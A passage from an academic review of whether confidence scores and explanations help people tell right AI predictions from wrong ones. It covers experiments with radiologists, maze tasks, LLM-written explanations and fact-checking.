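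On eight puzzles, the system gave right answers with high confidence or wrong answers with low confidence. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the system's advice. On seven others, it gave wrong answers with high confidence or right answers with low confidence, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. On the remaining five, its confidence was moderate.

Fregosi and colleagues call the first set calibrated and the second miscalibrated, but calibration usually refers to how often predictions with the same score are right. If a model is right on 90% of the predictions it scores at 90%, those scores are perfectly calibrated, even though the other 10% are confident mistakes. The experiment compares scores that are always higher for right answers than for wrong ones with scores that are always lower. It therefore tests discrimination more than calibration.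 Most real systems fall between these extremes, so their effect on people should too. All participants saw the same puzzles in each set, in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

Expressing low confidence in right answers was especially harmful. When people had a wrong answer and received right advice, the odds that they kept their answer rather than switched were about 6.0 if the system had expressed low confidence and 0.5 if it had expressed high confidence. High-confidence wrong advice also led people to abandon right answers more often than low-confidence wrong advice did (0.46 against 0.14 on a similar measure). Making the system sound cautious everywhere to prevent over-reliance would therefore have led participants in this experiment to miss many right answers.

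Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found in a 2022 paper that people sometimes decide better when a model's scores overstate its confidence. Fregosi and colleagues cite this finding, as do Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez. The finding makes some sense if people generally give advice too little weight, because inflated scores push them closer to the right amount. But inflated scores also make the model's mistakes more persuasive, and a person who found out about the inflation would have reason to discount every later score.

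### Radiologists and model probabilities

The largest test with experts suggests that giving a model's predictions too little weight is not the only problem. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays. For each possible condition, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether to follow it up. Along with the X-ray, they saw the model's probability, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers compared the answers with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because many of these conditions have no definitive test.

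A research group published the model in 2019, and newer ones may well be better. Its predictions still agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did, and its AUROC for telling patients with a condition from those without it was 0.85. An ideal combination of its probabilities with the radiologists' own would have reached an AUROC of 0.88, so the radiologists had information that was missing from the model's predictions.

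Seeing the model's probabilities didn't improve the radiologists' judgements on average, although it narrowed the gap between their own probabilities and the model's by 18%. It helped in some cases and did harm in others. Radiologists did better when the model gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. Seeing the probabilities also helped when they had initially been uncertain, and did harm when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. Seeing the clinical history did improve their judgements on average, bringing them about 4% closer to the specialists'.

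Someone who correctly combined the model's probability with their own judgment could only gain from seeing it, so the radiologists must have been making mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues found that the data were best explained by two errors together. The radiologists gave the model's probabilities too little weight compared with their own views, and they treated the two as independent even though both depended on the same X-ray. The second error caused the harm because it counted the same evidence twice. The first error alone would only have reduced the benefit.

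A middling probability can be very misleading. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain condition, and a faint shadow on the X-ray leads the radiologist to put the chance at 30%. The model gives 50%, which is strong evidence for the condition compared with one in ten, even though it looks like indecision. The odds rule would raise her estimate from 30% to 79%. But if the model's prediction is based on the same shadow, her 30% already includes most of that evidence, and the right answer is much lower than 79%. A confident prediction that nothing is wrong causes less trouble, because it usually moves her towards the correct answer.

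Exaggerating the scores would make up for the first error but make the second worse. Incentives don't seem to help either, since radiologists who could earn a bonus for accuracy responded to the model in much the same way as the others. About 60% of the radiologists had used AI in radiology before, and all of them had seen the model's overall performance figures and 50 examples of its output. But they hadn't had a long run of cases with feedback, which might teach people when the model adds something new. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, as long as the errors persist, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the model alone.

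### What users can tell from an answer's wording

Users of language models often see no confidence score. They have to judge from the text of an answer how likely it is to be right, even when a fairly good score could be calculated from the model's own probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues measured what users lose by comparing their confidence with the model's. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each matches the accuracy of the answers, and the discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

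In one set of experiments, 301 people read answers with explanations from three models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions were hard enough that most participants had to rely on the text. When people read the models' default explanations, they overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

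The researchers then had the models write explanations that opened by expressing low, medium or high confidence. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the score that the researchers had calculated. Readers can therefore use verbal signals of confidence if those signals are informative. The researchers chose each explanation's level of confidence, so this result is compatible with the later findings that language models choose such words badly on their own.

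The size of the gaps in ordinary use is uncertain. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. People who expect a reasonably good assistant would overestimate its accuracy on these questions even if they read every answer carefully. The models were also much older than today's (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). The effect of length is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, because participants were more confident in longer answers even though these were no more likely to be right.

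## What an explanation can show about whether a prediction is right

Premise 2 of the argument for explanations is that an explanation carries information about how likely the prediction is to be right. The main objection is that software computes the explanation from the model and the patient's data, so the explanation can't contain information that wasn't already in the model or the data.

### The no-new-information argument

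*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that a rational agent who already has the patient's data and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation. The same data and prediction always produce the same explanation, so the agent could have worked it out in advance.

The odds rule leads to the same conclusion. Once the data and the prediction are fixed, the chance of getting this explanation is 100% whether or not the patient needs an intensive-care bed, so the explanation multiplies the odds by 1.

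Guo and colleagues show by the same argument that a rational agent who has all of the model's inputs gains nothing from the prediction either. A real surgeon can still gain a lot from it, because she can't work out for herself what thousands of earlier operations imply about this patient. Explanations can likewise help, but only people who fall short of the rational ideal, for example by pointing out a fact that a doctor missed when she skimmed a long record.

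Guo and colleagues also estimated how much useful information an explanation gives someone who sees nothing else. One example used hospital records and chest X-rays, and the decision was whether to perform a biopsy. They tested two feature-attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, and two kinds of explanation that showed a similar past case. All four contained much less useful information than the full data, though the past cases contained more than the attributions. None added much to the information already in the human decisions, which the researchers simulated from radiologists' reports.

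An explanation can change how well people do even when it contains little information. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment on fake hotel reviews and estimated that LIME's highlighting raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. The difference could easily be due to chance. An improvement in accuracy therefore isn't good evidence for premise 2.

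### Knowledge to compare the reasons with

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) asked what a person needs to detect a model's errors from its explanations. They distinguish knowing the true answer, knowing what the model would answer, and knowing whether the two differ. An explanation derived from the model alone can help someone guess a hidden prediction. But they prove that once the prediction is visible, a person can't learn anything more from the explanation about the true answer or the model's errors without "task-specific intuitions", meaning knowledge or beliefs about the subject.

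Their example is an alien who has to sort texts by topic but understands no human language. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of symbols with the sports category. But the alien can't tell whether the connection makes sense, so its best policy is to follow every prediction.

Despite this result, explanations could help people judge whether a prediction is right if developers compared earlier explanations with true outcomes. Confidence scores also come from the model and the input, yet they are usually higher for right predictions than for wrong ones, as the previous section described. The alien could use a score because someone had compared earlier scores with true outcomes, which is knowledge from outside the model. For explanations, Chen and colleagues suggest telling people, for instance, that the model is right 90% of the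 time when a certain word is important to its prediction. The explanation would then sort predictions into groups, and each group's success rate would be a confidence score.

People who know the subject perfectly don't need explanations to find errors. For example, any reader can see that a model is wrong when it labels a basketball report as cookery. Explanations are most likely to help people who can't work out the answer themselves but know enough to judge the model's reasons. According to Chen and colleagues, such people can judge whether a feature is relevant and whether it affects the prediction in the right direction. A doctor may know, for example, that a patient's room number shouldn't matter and that a failing kidney shouldn't lower the predicted risk of death.

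These judgements can be wrong. In the hotel experiment, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake review. Most people would call it irrelevant, but paid writers had invented the fake reviews of Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to name the city rather than a particular street. Someone who rejected predictions based on "Chicago" would have rejected good ones. Chen and colleagues use the word as an example both of a feature that people rightly reject and of one that could teach them something.

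The model's reasons help the surgeon judge a prediction only if they look odd to her more often when the prediction is wrong than when it is right, or less often. If they look odd at the same rate in both cases, they don't help her. Suppose a model is right about 80 patients in 100, and she finds its reasons odd for 6 of the 20 wrong predictions and 8 of the 80 right ones. A prediction with odd reasons then has a 57% chance of being right (8 out of 14), and one with sensible reasons has an 84% chance (72 out of 86). Odd reasons should therefore make her much more doubtful, and sensible ones only a little more confident. But if the question has only two possible answers and both mistakes are equally bad, she should still accept a prediction with odd reasons unless she has other evidence against it, because it is more likely to be right than wrong.

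### When the reasons look wrong

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of a suspicious reason, which comes from a project in the mid-1990s. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Their most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read. Another method produced readable rules, and one of these predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

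Pneumonia patients with asthma in the data really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A model that recommended treating them at home because of their low risk would have put them in danger.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. So they chose logistic regression, a simpler model whose weights they could read and change, even though its AUROC on one set of patients was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the networks. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. It was at least as accurate as the less readable models they compared it with, and they could see that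 it treated asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk.

Whether the low-risk prediction is correct depends on what the hospital uses it for. It is correct for people with asthma who get the usual care, but it is a bad guide to what would happen if they stayed at home. Caruana (2022) made this point in a talk, saying that a pneumonia model of this kind is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

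A confidence score would probably have made matters worse, because most of the asthma patients in the records survived, as predicted, so a score checked against those records would have been high. The odd reason exposed a problem that no comparison with past outcomes could have revealed. This makes the case the strongest support for premise 2. It also fits Doshi-Velez and Kim's view that people need explanations when the stated problem leaves out something important. Here the records left out what would have happened without intensive care. But the researchers recognised the problem only because they already knew that asthma is dangerous, and they found it by reading a rule that applied to every patient, not an explanation of one prediction.

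An odd reason for a prediction may reveal little about whether that prediction is right. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise wolves on only 20 pictures and tested it on 60 more. It predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. They showed students ten of its predictions. Five were "wolf", all based on the snow, and four of those five were right. A student who rejected every prediction based on snow would have rejected four right answers and one wrong one.

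An explanation showing that the classifier relies on snow to tell wolves from huskies also shows where its past accuracy stops being relevant. If huskies stand in snow as often as wolves do in a new set of pictures, the prediction doesn't help tell them apart and deserves no weight. Fok and Weld add that when a prediction is right for the wrong reason, a person who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer. Even if she doesn't, she still has to solve the problem from the beginning, so the explanation hasn't saved her any work.

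### When the reasons look right

A wrong prediction can also have a sensible reason. In an example from Fok and Weld, a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme. The praise is real and relevant to whether the review is positive. But the reviewer then complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. Someone who reads only the highlighted words will find the prediction convincing, and would have to read the rest to discover the mistake.

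Fok and Weld think that explanations rarely expose a model's error clearly. If a model for diagnosing lung cancer highlights something outside the lung, the doctor should be suspicious. More often, a model that makes an error has used reasonable evidence and reached the wrong conclusion, and its explanation may look much the same as it would for a right prediction.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

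Fok and Weld conclude that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the model's answer. In their clearest example, a person has to decide whether there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, she must search the maze herself or accept the model's answer unchecked. If the model predicts that there is a way through and gives a path, she can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. She can benefit even from a model that is less accurate than she is, because she can accept the valid paths and solve the other mazes herself.

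For many problems in computer science, finding a solution may take a very long time, but checking one is quick. A passage from a reliable source can make the answer to a factual question similarly quick to check. If a model answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and shows an encyclopedia entry that gives his birthplace, the reader can check the answer at once. A heat map, which colours the words or parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, seldom lets the reader check whether the prediction is right.

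| Explanation | What the person can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A path drawn through a maze | Whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall | Nothing if the path is valid; if it isn't, another path may exist |
| A passage that contains the answer | Whether the passage supports the answer | Whether the source is genuine and reliable |
| A heat map on a review | Whether the coloured words are relevant | Whether the rest of the review outweighs them |

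Whether an explanation helps also depends on the question. Fok and Weld suggest that drawing 90% of the path might be enough, since the person could easily finish it. If she instead had to say which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit wouldn't help much, because she would still have to find paths to the others. They expect that showing the shortest path to all three would help, but she would then have to trust that each path was the shortest, because measuring a path doesn't show that no shorter one exists.

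As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation helped people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the model together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when people saw the prediction and a confidence score without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The tasks in the first five were also all mazes or questions with definite answers, which may suit cooperation with a model for other reasons.

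Guo and colleagues disagree that an explanation has to help people verify the answer. They argue that information that doesn't reveal whether the answer is right can still be useful if it leads people to make better use of what they already know. Even a general warning that a model is unreliable could do this. Their objection seems right. When the surgeon learns that the scheduling model added 25 minutes for an earlier abdominal operation, she finds out where her own knowledge matters, although she hasn't verified the prediction of 140 minutes.

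The most useful fact to mention will therefore vary from one person to another. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) models explanation as an attempt to be useful to a listener who faces a decision. In the model, speakers tend to mention causes the listener doesn't know about, and the cause worth mentioning depends on the decision. A standard list of the largest contributions doesn't take into account what the listener knows or what decision they face. It might begin with the patient's age, which the surgeon knows, and leave out an old operation she hasn't heard about.

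### Predictions about the future

The surgeon can't check the predicted length of an operation as she would check a path through a maze, because the operation hasn't happened yet. Most predictions in hospitals, courts and banks are like this, so the verification argument seems to be of little use there. Fok and Weld largely accept this. Whether a defendant reoffends, for example, depends partly on events that neither the judge nor the model can foresee. If 70% of patients exactly like a given patient need a bed, the best possible prediction will be wrong for the other 30%, and no explanation could show which patients those are.

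The surgeon can check whether a forecast is a reasonable estimate, even if she can't check whether it will come true. For example, she might discover that the earlier abdominal operation belongs in another patient's record. The pneumonia data contained 46 facts about each patient, too many for a doctor to recheck every time, but a feature attribution could show which of them mattered most to the prediction. This kind of check is better at finding faults than at confirming a prediction, because even if every important fact is correct and relevant, the model may have combined them badly or lacked information that only the surgeon has.

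### Faithfulness and plausibility

If the earlier operation never took place, the surgeon might subtract the 25 minutes and book 115. This correction works only if the explanation is faithful. Suppose the model actually added 5 minutes for the operation and 20 for the patient's age, but the explanation attributed all 25 to the operation. She should then have subtracted only 5 minutes and booked 135. She could not have spotted the error from the explanation, because 25 minutes for an abdominal operation sounds reasonable.

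An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it seems to the person reading it, which doesn't depend on its faithfulness. An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, as in this example, or faithful but implausible, like one that correctly reports that a model relied on "Chicago". Even an explanation that is both plausible and faithful doesn't guarantee that the prediction is right. The model in the film example, for instance, may really have relied on the highlighted praise.

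Some definitions of a good explanation are close to a definition of a plausible one. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014), which is about explaining observations, says a good explanation should provide "cognitive relief" by making what it explains less surprising. If this standard were applied to predictions, an explanation that made a wrong prediction seem natural would count as good.

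Users can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, so developers have to test it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models that used at most ten words for each prediction, so the researchers knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of them. With complex models, researchers don't know in advance what a correct explanation would be. Orgad and colleagues recommend changing the part of the model that an explanation identifies as the cause, then checking that the output changes as expected and that unrelated behaviour stays the same.

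Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than its verifiability. People often reach an answer by intuition and then find an argument for it. The argument doesn't describe how they reached the answer, but others can still check it. Likewise, a valid path through a maze proves that there is a way out, even if the model found its answer by some other method. A complete list of a large model's numerical weights might be perfectly faithful but far too long to use.

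This is convincing when the person can check the answer itself. When she can't, she has to use the explanation as evidence about the model, so the explanation must be faithful. The pneumonia researchers needed to know that the model really treated asthma as a sign of low risk, and the surgeon needs to know that her model really added 25 minutes.

### Measuring how strongly each fact supports the prediction

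LIME and SHAP score each input by its effect on the model's probability, which already includes the prior odds. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues instead built explanations from the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly each fact supports one answer over another. The measure goes back to Charles Peirce in 1878, and the statistician I. J. Good later popularized it.

Suppose one patient in ten needs an intensive-care bed. The model treats a low oxygen reading as multiplying the odds by 6, the patient's age as multiplying them by 3, and normal blood pressure as halving them. An explanation would show the logarithms of these factors, so that the surgeon could add them up:

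| | Factor | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds (1 to 9) | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| Low oxygen reading | 6 | +1.79 |
| Age | 3 | +1.10 |
| Normal blood pressure | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Final odds (1 to 1) | 1 | 0 |

Together, the facts are strong evidence of a need for the bed, but because the need is rare, the probability is only 50%. If the surgeon knows that the oxygen sensor was faulty, she can remove the factor of 6, which lowers the odds to 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%. From a ranking of the inputs, she would have learned that the oxygen reading was important, but not how far to move her estimate.

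The subtraction is exact only if the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Otherwise, the amounts can depend on the order in which the method counts the facts. When a prediction has many possible answers, the method explains it in stages. It might first show why the model favours a viral disease over a bacterial one, and then why it favours flu over other viruses.

The weights also describe how the model uses the evidence, and the model may use it wrongly. If a model doesn't already calculate the quantities that the method needs, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate them from its predictions instead of the true outcomes. For the pneumonia model, the explanation would have presented asthma as evidence that the patient would survive. Using true outcomes wouldn't have solved this problem, because the patients with asthma did survive more often, and a doctor would still have needed to know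 why.

The format takes some effort to understand. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine learning practitioners as they used these explanations to answer questions about a model that sorted news articles by topic. Seven had trouble with prior probabilities during the tutorial, which took about 40 minutes, and most participants ended up ignoring the priors or using them wrongly. Most still answered the main questions correctly, though two made mistakes because they confused negative weights with negative input values. The questions were about why the model had made its predictions, so we can't tell from the interviews whether the explanations would have helped anyone recognise the wrong ones.

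## Whether people tell right predictions from wrong ones better with explanations

Premise 3 is that people can use explanations to adjust how much weight they give a prediction. If so, explanations should help the surgeon tell right predictions from wrong ones, not just make her more likely to follow every prediction. We can't tell which has happened from her accuracy alone.

Suppose a model predicts whether each of 100 patients needs an intensive-care bed, and it is right about 80 of them. The table shows the surgeon's decisions without explanations, with imaginary explanations that only reassure her, and with imaginary explanations that help her spot the model's errors.

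| | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Discernment | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 60 of 80 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 25 points | 70 |
| Reassuring explanations | 72 of 80 (90%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 25 points | 79 |
| Informative explanations | 64 of 80 (80%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 55 points | 79 |

Both kinds of explanation lead her to nine more right decisions. But the reassuring explanations don't change how well she tells right predictions from wrong ones, and the hospital could have got the same improvement by asking her to follow the model more often.

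When a question has two possible answers, the change in her accuracy depends on how much more often she follows each kind of prediction:

change in accuracy = model's accuracy × rise in following right predictions − (1 − model's accuracy) × rise in following wrong predictions

If explanations make a person 10 percentage points more likely to accept right predictions and wrong ones alike, their accuracy rises by 6 points if the model is right 80% of the time, but doesn't change if the model is right half the time. Explanations can therefore look useful in an experiment with a very accurate model even if they don't help people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

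### Models no better than people

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that, in many early experiments reporting success with explanations, people did better with a model and its explanations than on their own, but the model alone did better still. In one test with fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the model was right 87.0% of the time. People who follow such an accurate model more often will probably do better, whether or not they understand its reasons.

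Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as the average person. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The explanations highlighted the words in a review that influenced the model's prediction and gave written reasons for the LSAT answers. A comparison group saw the model's predictions and confidence scores without explanations.

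People and model together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on the results with confidence scores. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right. As a result, people were often more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

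A smaller pilot by Bansal and colleagues suggests one reason. Three groups of 50 people judged 50 beer reviews. One kind of explanation highlighted only the words that supported the prediction, while another also highlighted words for the opposite answer in a different colour. The one-sided kind increased acceptance of wrong predictions more, perhaps because readers stopped at the highlighted praise. But people were still more accurate overall with one-sided explanations than with two-sided ones. In the main experiment, the researchers tried showing both sides only when the model's confidence was low, which didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

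Other experiments from these years had conflicting results. Schemmer and colleagues listed five studies that tested feature attributions for individual predictions. By the studies' own measures, the attributions improved reliance in two, made it worse in two and had no effect in one. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment with 200 participants, explanations led people to switch to right predictions more often, as described earlier, but that alone doesn't show that people got better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

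### Written reasons from language models

Highlighted words can be hard to interpret, so the explanations in these experiments may have been too crude. Language models can now give reasons in clear prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prose explanations make a difference. The 320 participants predicted either whether people in census records earned more than a threshold income or whether students would pass a course. Each participant saw 20 predictions from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the instructions the researchers gave it.

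A quarter of the participants saw only the predictions. The others also read an explanation written in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive prose. The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People who read the neutral version followed the model significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. The extremely persuasive version didn't raise reliance significantly, and it made people take longer to decide.

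With a model that is right 70% of the time, following right and wrong predictions each 10 points more often should raise accuracy by 4 points. Such a small gain would be hard to detect with 80 people reading each kind of text, so the flat accuracy isn't decisive. But Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions had risen at least as much as reliance on right ones. They hadn't planned this comparison and didn't report a statistical test of it, so it only suggests that the explanations may have made people slightly worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

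The researchers used an older language model. They also generated explanations with newer models and found them similar enough to the older model's to expect much the same results, though they didn't test the newer explanations on people.

In all of these experiments, participants saw the prediction and the explanation together. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, revealed them in stages. Twenty-seven master's students had to find the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They answered first without the model, then again after seeing its prediction, and could change their answer once more after seeing a heat map or a written explanation.

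The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the prediction and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the prediction (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation, even though their answers were no more accurate.

The explanations didn't seem to help students spot the model's errors either. When a student's first answer differed from a wrong prediction, the student was right about 34% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. The students had already reconsidered each puzzle once when they saw the explanation, and people might use an explanation more if they saw it before deciding what to do with the prediction.

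### Discernment without explanations

People can tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent even without explanations, which makes these results more surprising. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people who saw only the prediction followed right ones more often than wrong ones, and this gap appeared larger for them than for people who also read explanations.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found a large gap when 208 people checked factual claims. A language model labelled each of eight claims true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open the two documents behind each label, and decided whether to use the label or do more research. One group also read reasons for the label, and another read reasons for the model's certainty, such as a conflict between the documents.

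| | Used right labels | Used wrong labels | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Reasons for the label | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

The differences between the groups were not significant. The certainty percentages can't have helped participants tell right labels from wrong ones, because the researchers had chosen claims for which the model was right equally often at high and low certainty. Participants still used 62.6% of the high-certainty labels and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. They probably judged whether labels were right from the documents, which 64% of them opened for every claim. Participants who declined a right label had only asked for more research, so these figures measure how well people judged the labels, not how many claims they would finally have got right.

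Professionals can also tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent in real decisions. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A model gives each report a risk score, but for a time a technical fault caused it to show some wrong scores, and the researchers could work out the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the model's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

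The study by De-Arteaga and colleagues shows that experienced people don't always need reasons from a model to recognise that something has gone wrong. However, the staff heard the caller's allegation, which was information the model lacked, and the errors may have been easier to notice than most because they came from faulty inputs. The study also compared the displayed scores with the scores the model should have produced, so it doesn't show that staff can detect when a correctly calculated score is a bad guide to a child's safety.

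People can already tell some right predictions from wrong ones without an explanation, so an explanation helps only if it makes them better at this. It can make them worse if they spend time on the model's reasons that they would otherwise have spent on the case.

### Transparent models and overlooked errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum of an apartment's features, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms. It used two features for some participants and eight for others. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, so any difference between the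 groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned their actual prices, then estimated the prices of twelve more. Ten of these were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high. Before each prediction, participants who had a model guessed what it would predict, which let the researchers measure how well they understood it.

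People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have helped them. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see the weights corrected the model's mistake less than people who couldn't.

People may have been so occupied with the numbers that they didn't notice the odd combination of rooms, or they may have trusted the model more because they could see how it worked. The later experiments favour the first explanation. When participants gave their own estimate before seeing the model, those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between people who could see the weights and those who couldn't almost disappeared.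 The note should have helped less if people had been following the model mainly because they understood it.

These participants saw how a whole model worked, not a separate explanation for each prediction. A surgeon who reads that the model added 25 minutes for an earlier operation has less to take in than someone studying eight weights. But she could make the same mistake and, while checking the 25 minutes, overlook something important that the explanation doesn't mention.

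### When checking costs less than doing the task

People faced with a prediction can accept it, work out the answer themselves or use the explanation to check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of each option against what a right answer is worth to them. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will do neither and accept the prediction.

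Suppose a person earns 50 cents for each right answer, the model is right 80% of the time, and checking its predictions would raise her chance of being right to 95%. Checking then gains her 7.5 cents on average. If she would give up 3 cents to avoid the effort, she should check. If a right answer earned her only 1 cent, checking would gain her just 0.15 cents on average, so she should accept the prediction even though she will sometimes be wrong.

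Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes, which let them vary the effort exactly. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path passed through a wall.

In the main study, 340 people worked on small, medium or large mazes. On small mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance, because the mazes were easy to solve without them. On the largest mazes, people shown the highlighted path followed wrong predictions less often than people shown only the prediction. They were also more accurate overall, which suggests that they hadn't simply become more suspicious of all predictions.

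The researchers then made the explanations harder to use by showing other participants the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") next to the maze. These participants followed wrong predictions more often than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as often as people who saw no explanation. The list contained the same information as the highlighting, so the difference came from the extra effort of using it.

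Making the errors more obvious had the opposite effect. When the highlighting turned blue after crossing a wall, 15 people working on large mazes never followed a wrong prediction. But each saw only three wrong predictions, for a total of 45. If people actually followed 6% of wrong predictions, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none followed in 45 independent decisions, so the result doesn't show that over-reliance disappears.

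In another study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer. They followed wrong predictions less often when the bonus was 50 cents. Highlighted paths reduced over-reliance in that study too. In the last study, 76 people valued explanations more when they were easier to follow and when the mazes were harder.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected highlighted paths to reduce over-reliance on medium mazes too, but they found no clear reduction. They suggested afterwards that these mazes weren't hard enough. That may be right, but researchers can explain away almost any result by appealing to effort unless they measure the effort beforehand. One possible measure is the amount people would pay for an explanation.

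The mazes also suited explanations unusually well, because a path is much easier to check than a list of what contributed to an operation's predicted length. On the cost account, a confusing explanation will probably go unread at the hospital, but making it easier to read won't help if right and wrong predictions come with equally sensible reasons.

### Sources and quotations

An explanation can also point people to something they can check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a language model's answers included sources, people relied less on wrong answers and more appropriately on right ones. This is the pattern premise 3 requires. The paper adds that sources will presumably not help if they are poor or their links are broken.

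It also identifies inconsistencies as a useful warning. A language model can contradict itself within a single explanation, and even a reader who knows nothing about the subject can see that two statements can't both be true. But if the model makes the same mistake throughout, the explanation gives no such warning.

Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on the links in a model's answers. In their own experiment, the documents appeared in the same window as the model's label, and almost everyone opened some. Of the people who had no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who read reasons for the label and 55% of those who read reasons for the certainty. The groups were about equally good at telling right labels from wrong ones, so the explanations may have saved some reading without making the decisions worse. A busy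 fact-checker might want them for that reason, even if they don't improve her judgement.

Explanations can contain useful information that people don't notice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who worked in teams with AI systems. Each team answered a question, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI answer was right 59.4% of the time.

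Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether players would choose its answer. The best predictors of a right answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accurate) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72%). Players' choices depended more on superficial features, such as the presence of quotations (70%) and similarity to the wording of the question (66%). Citing evidence from the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both.

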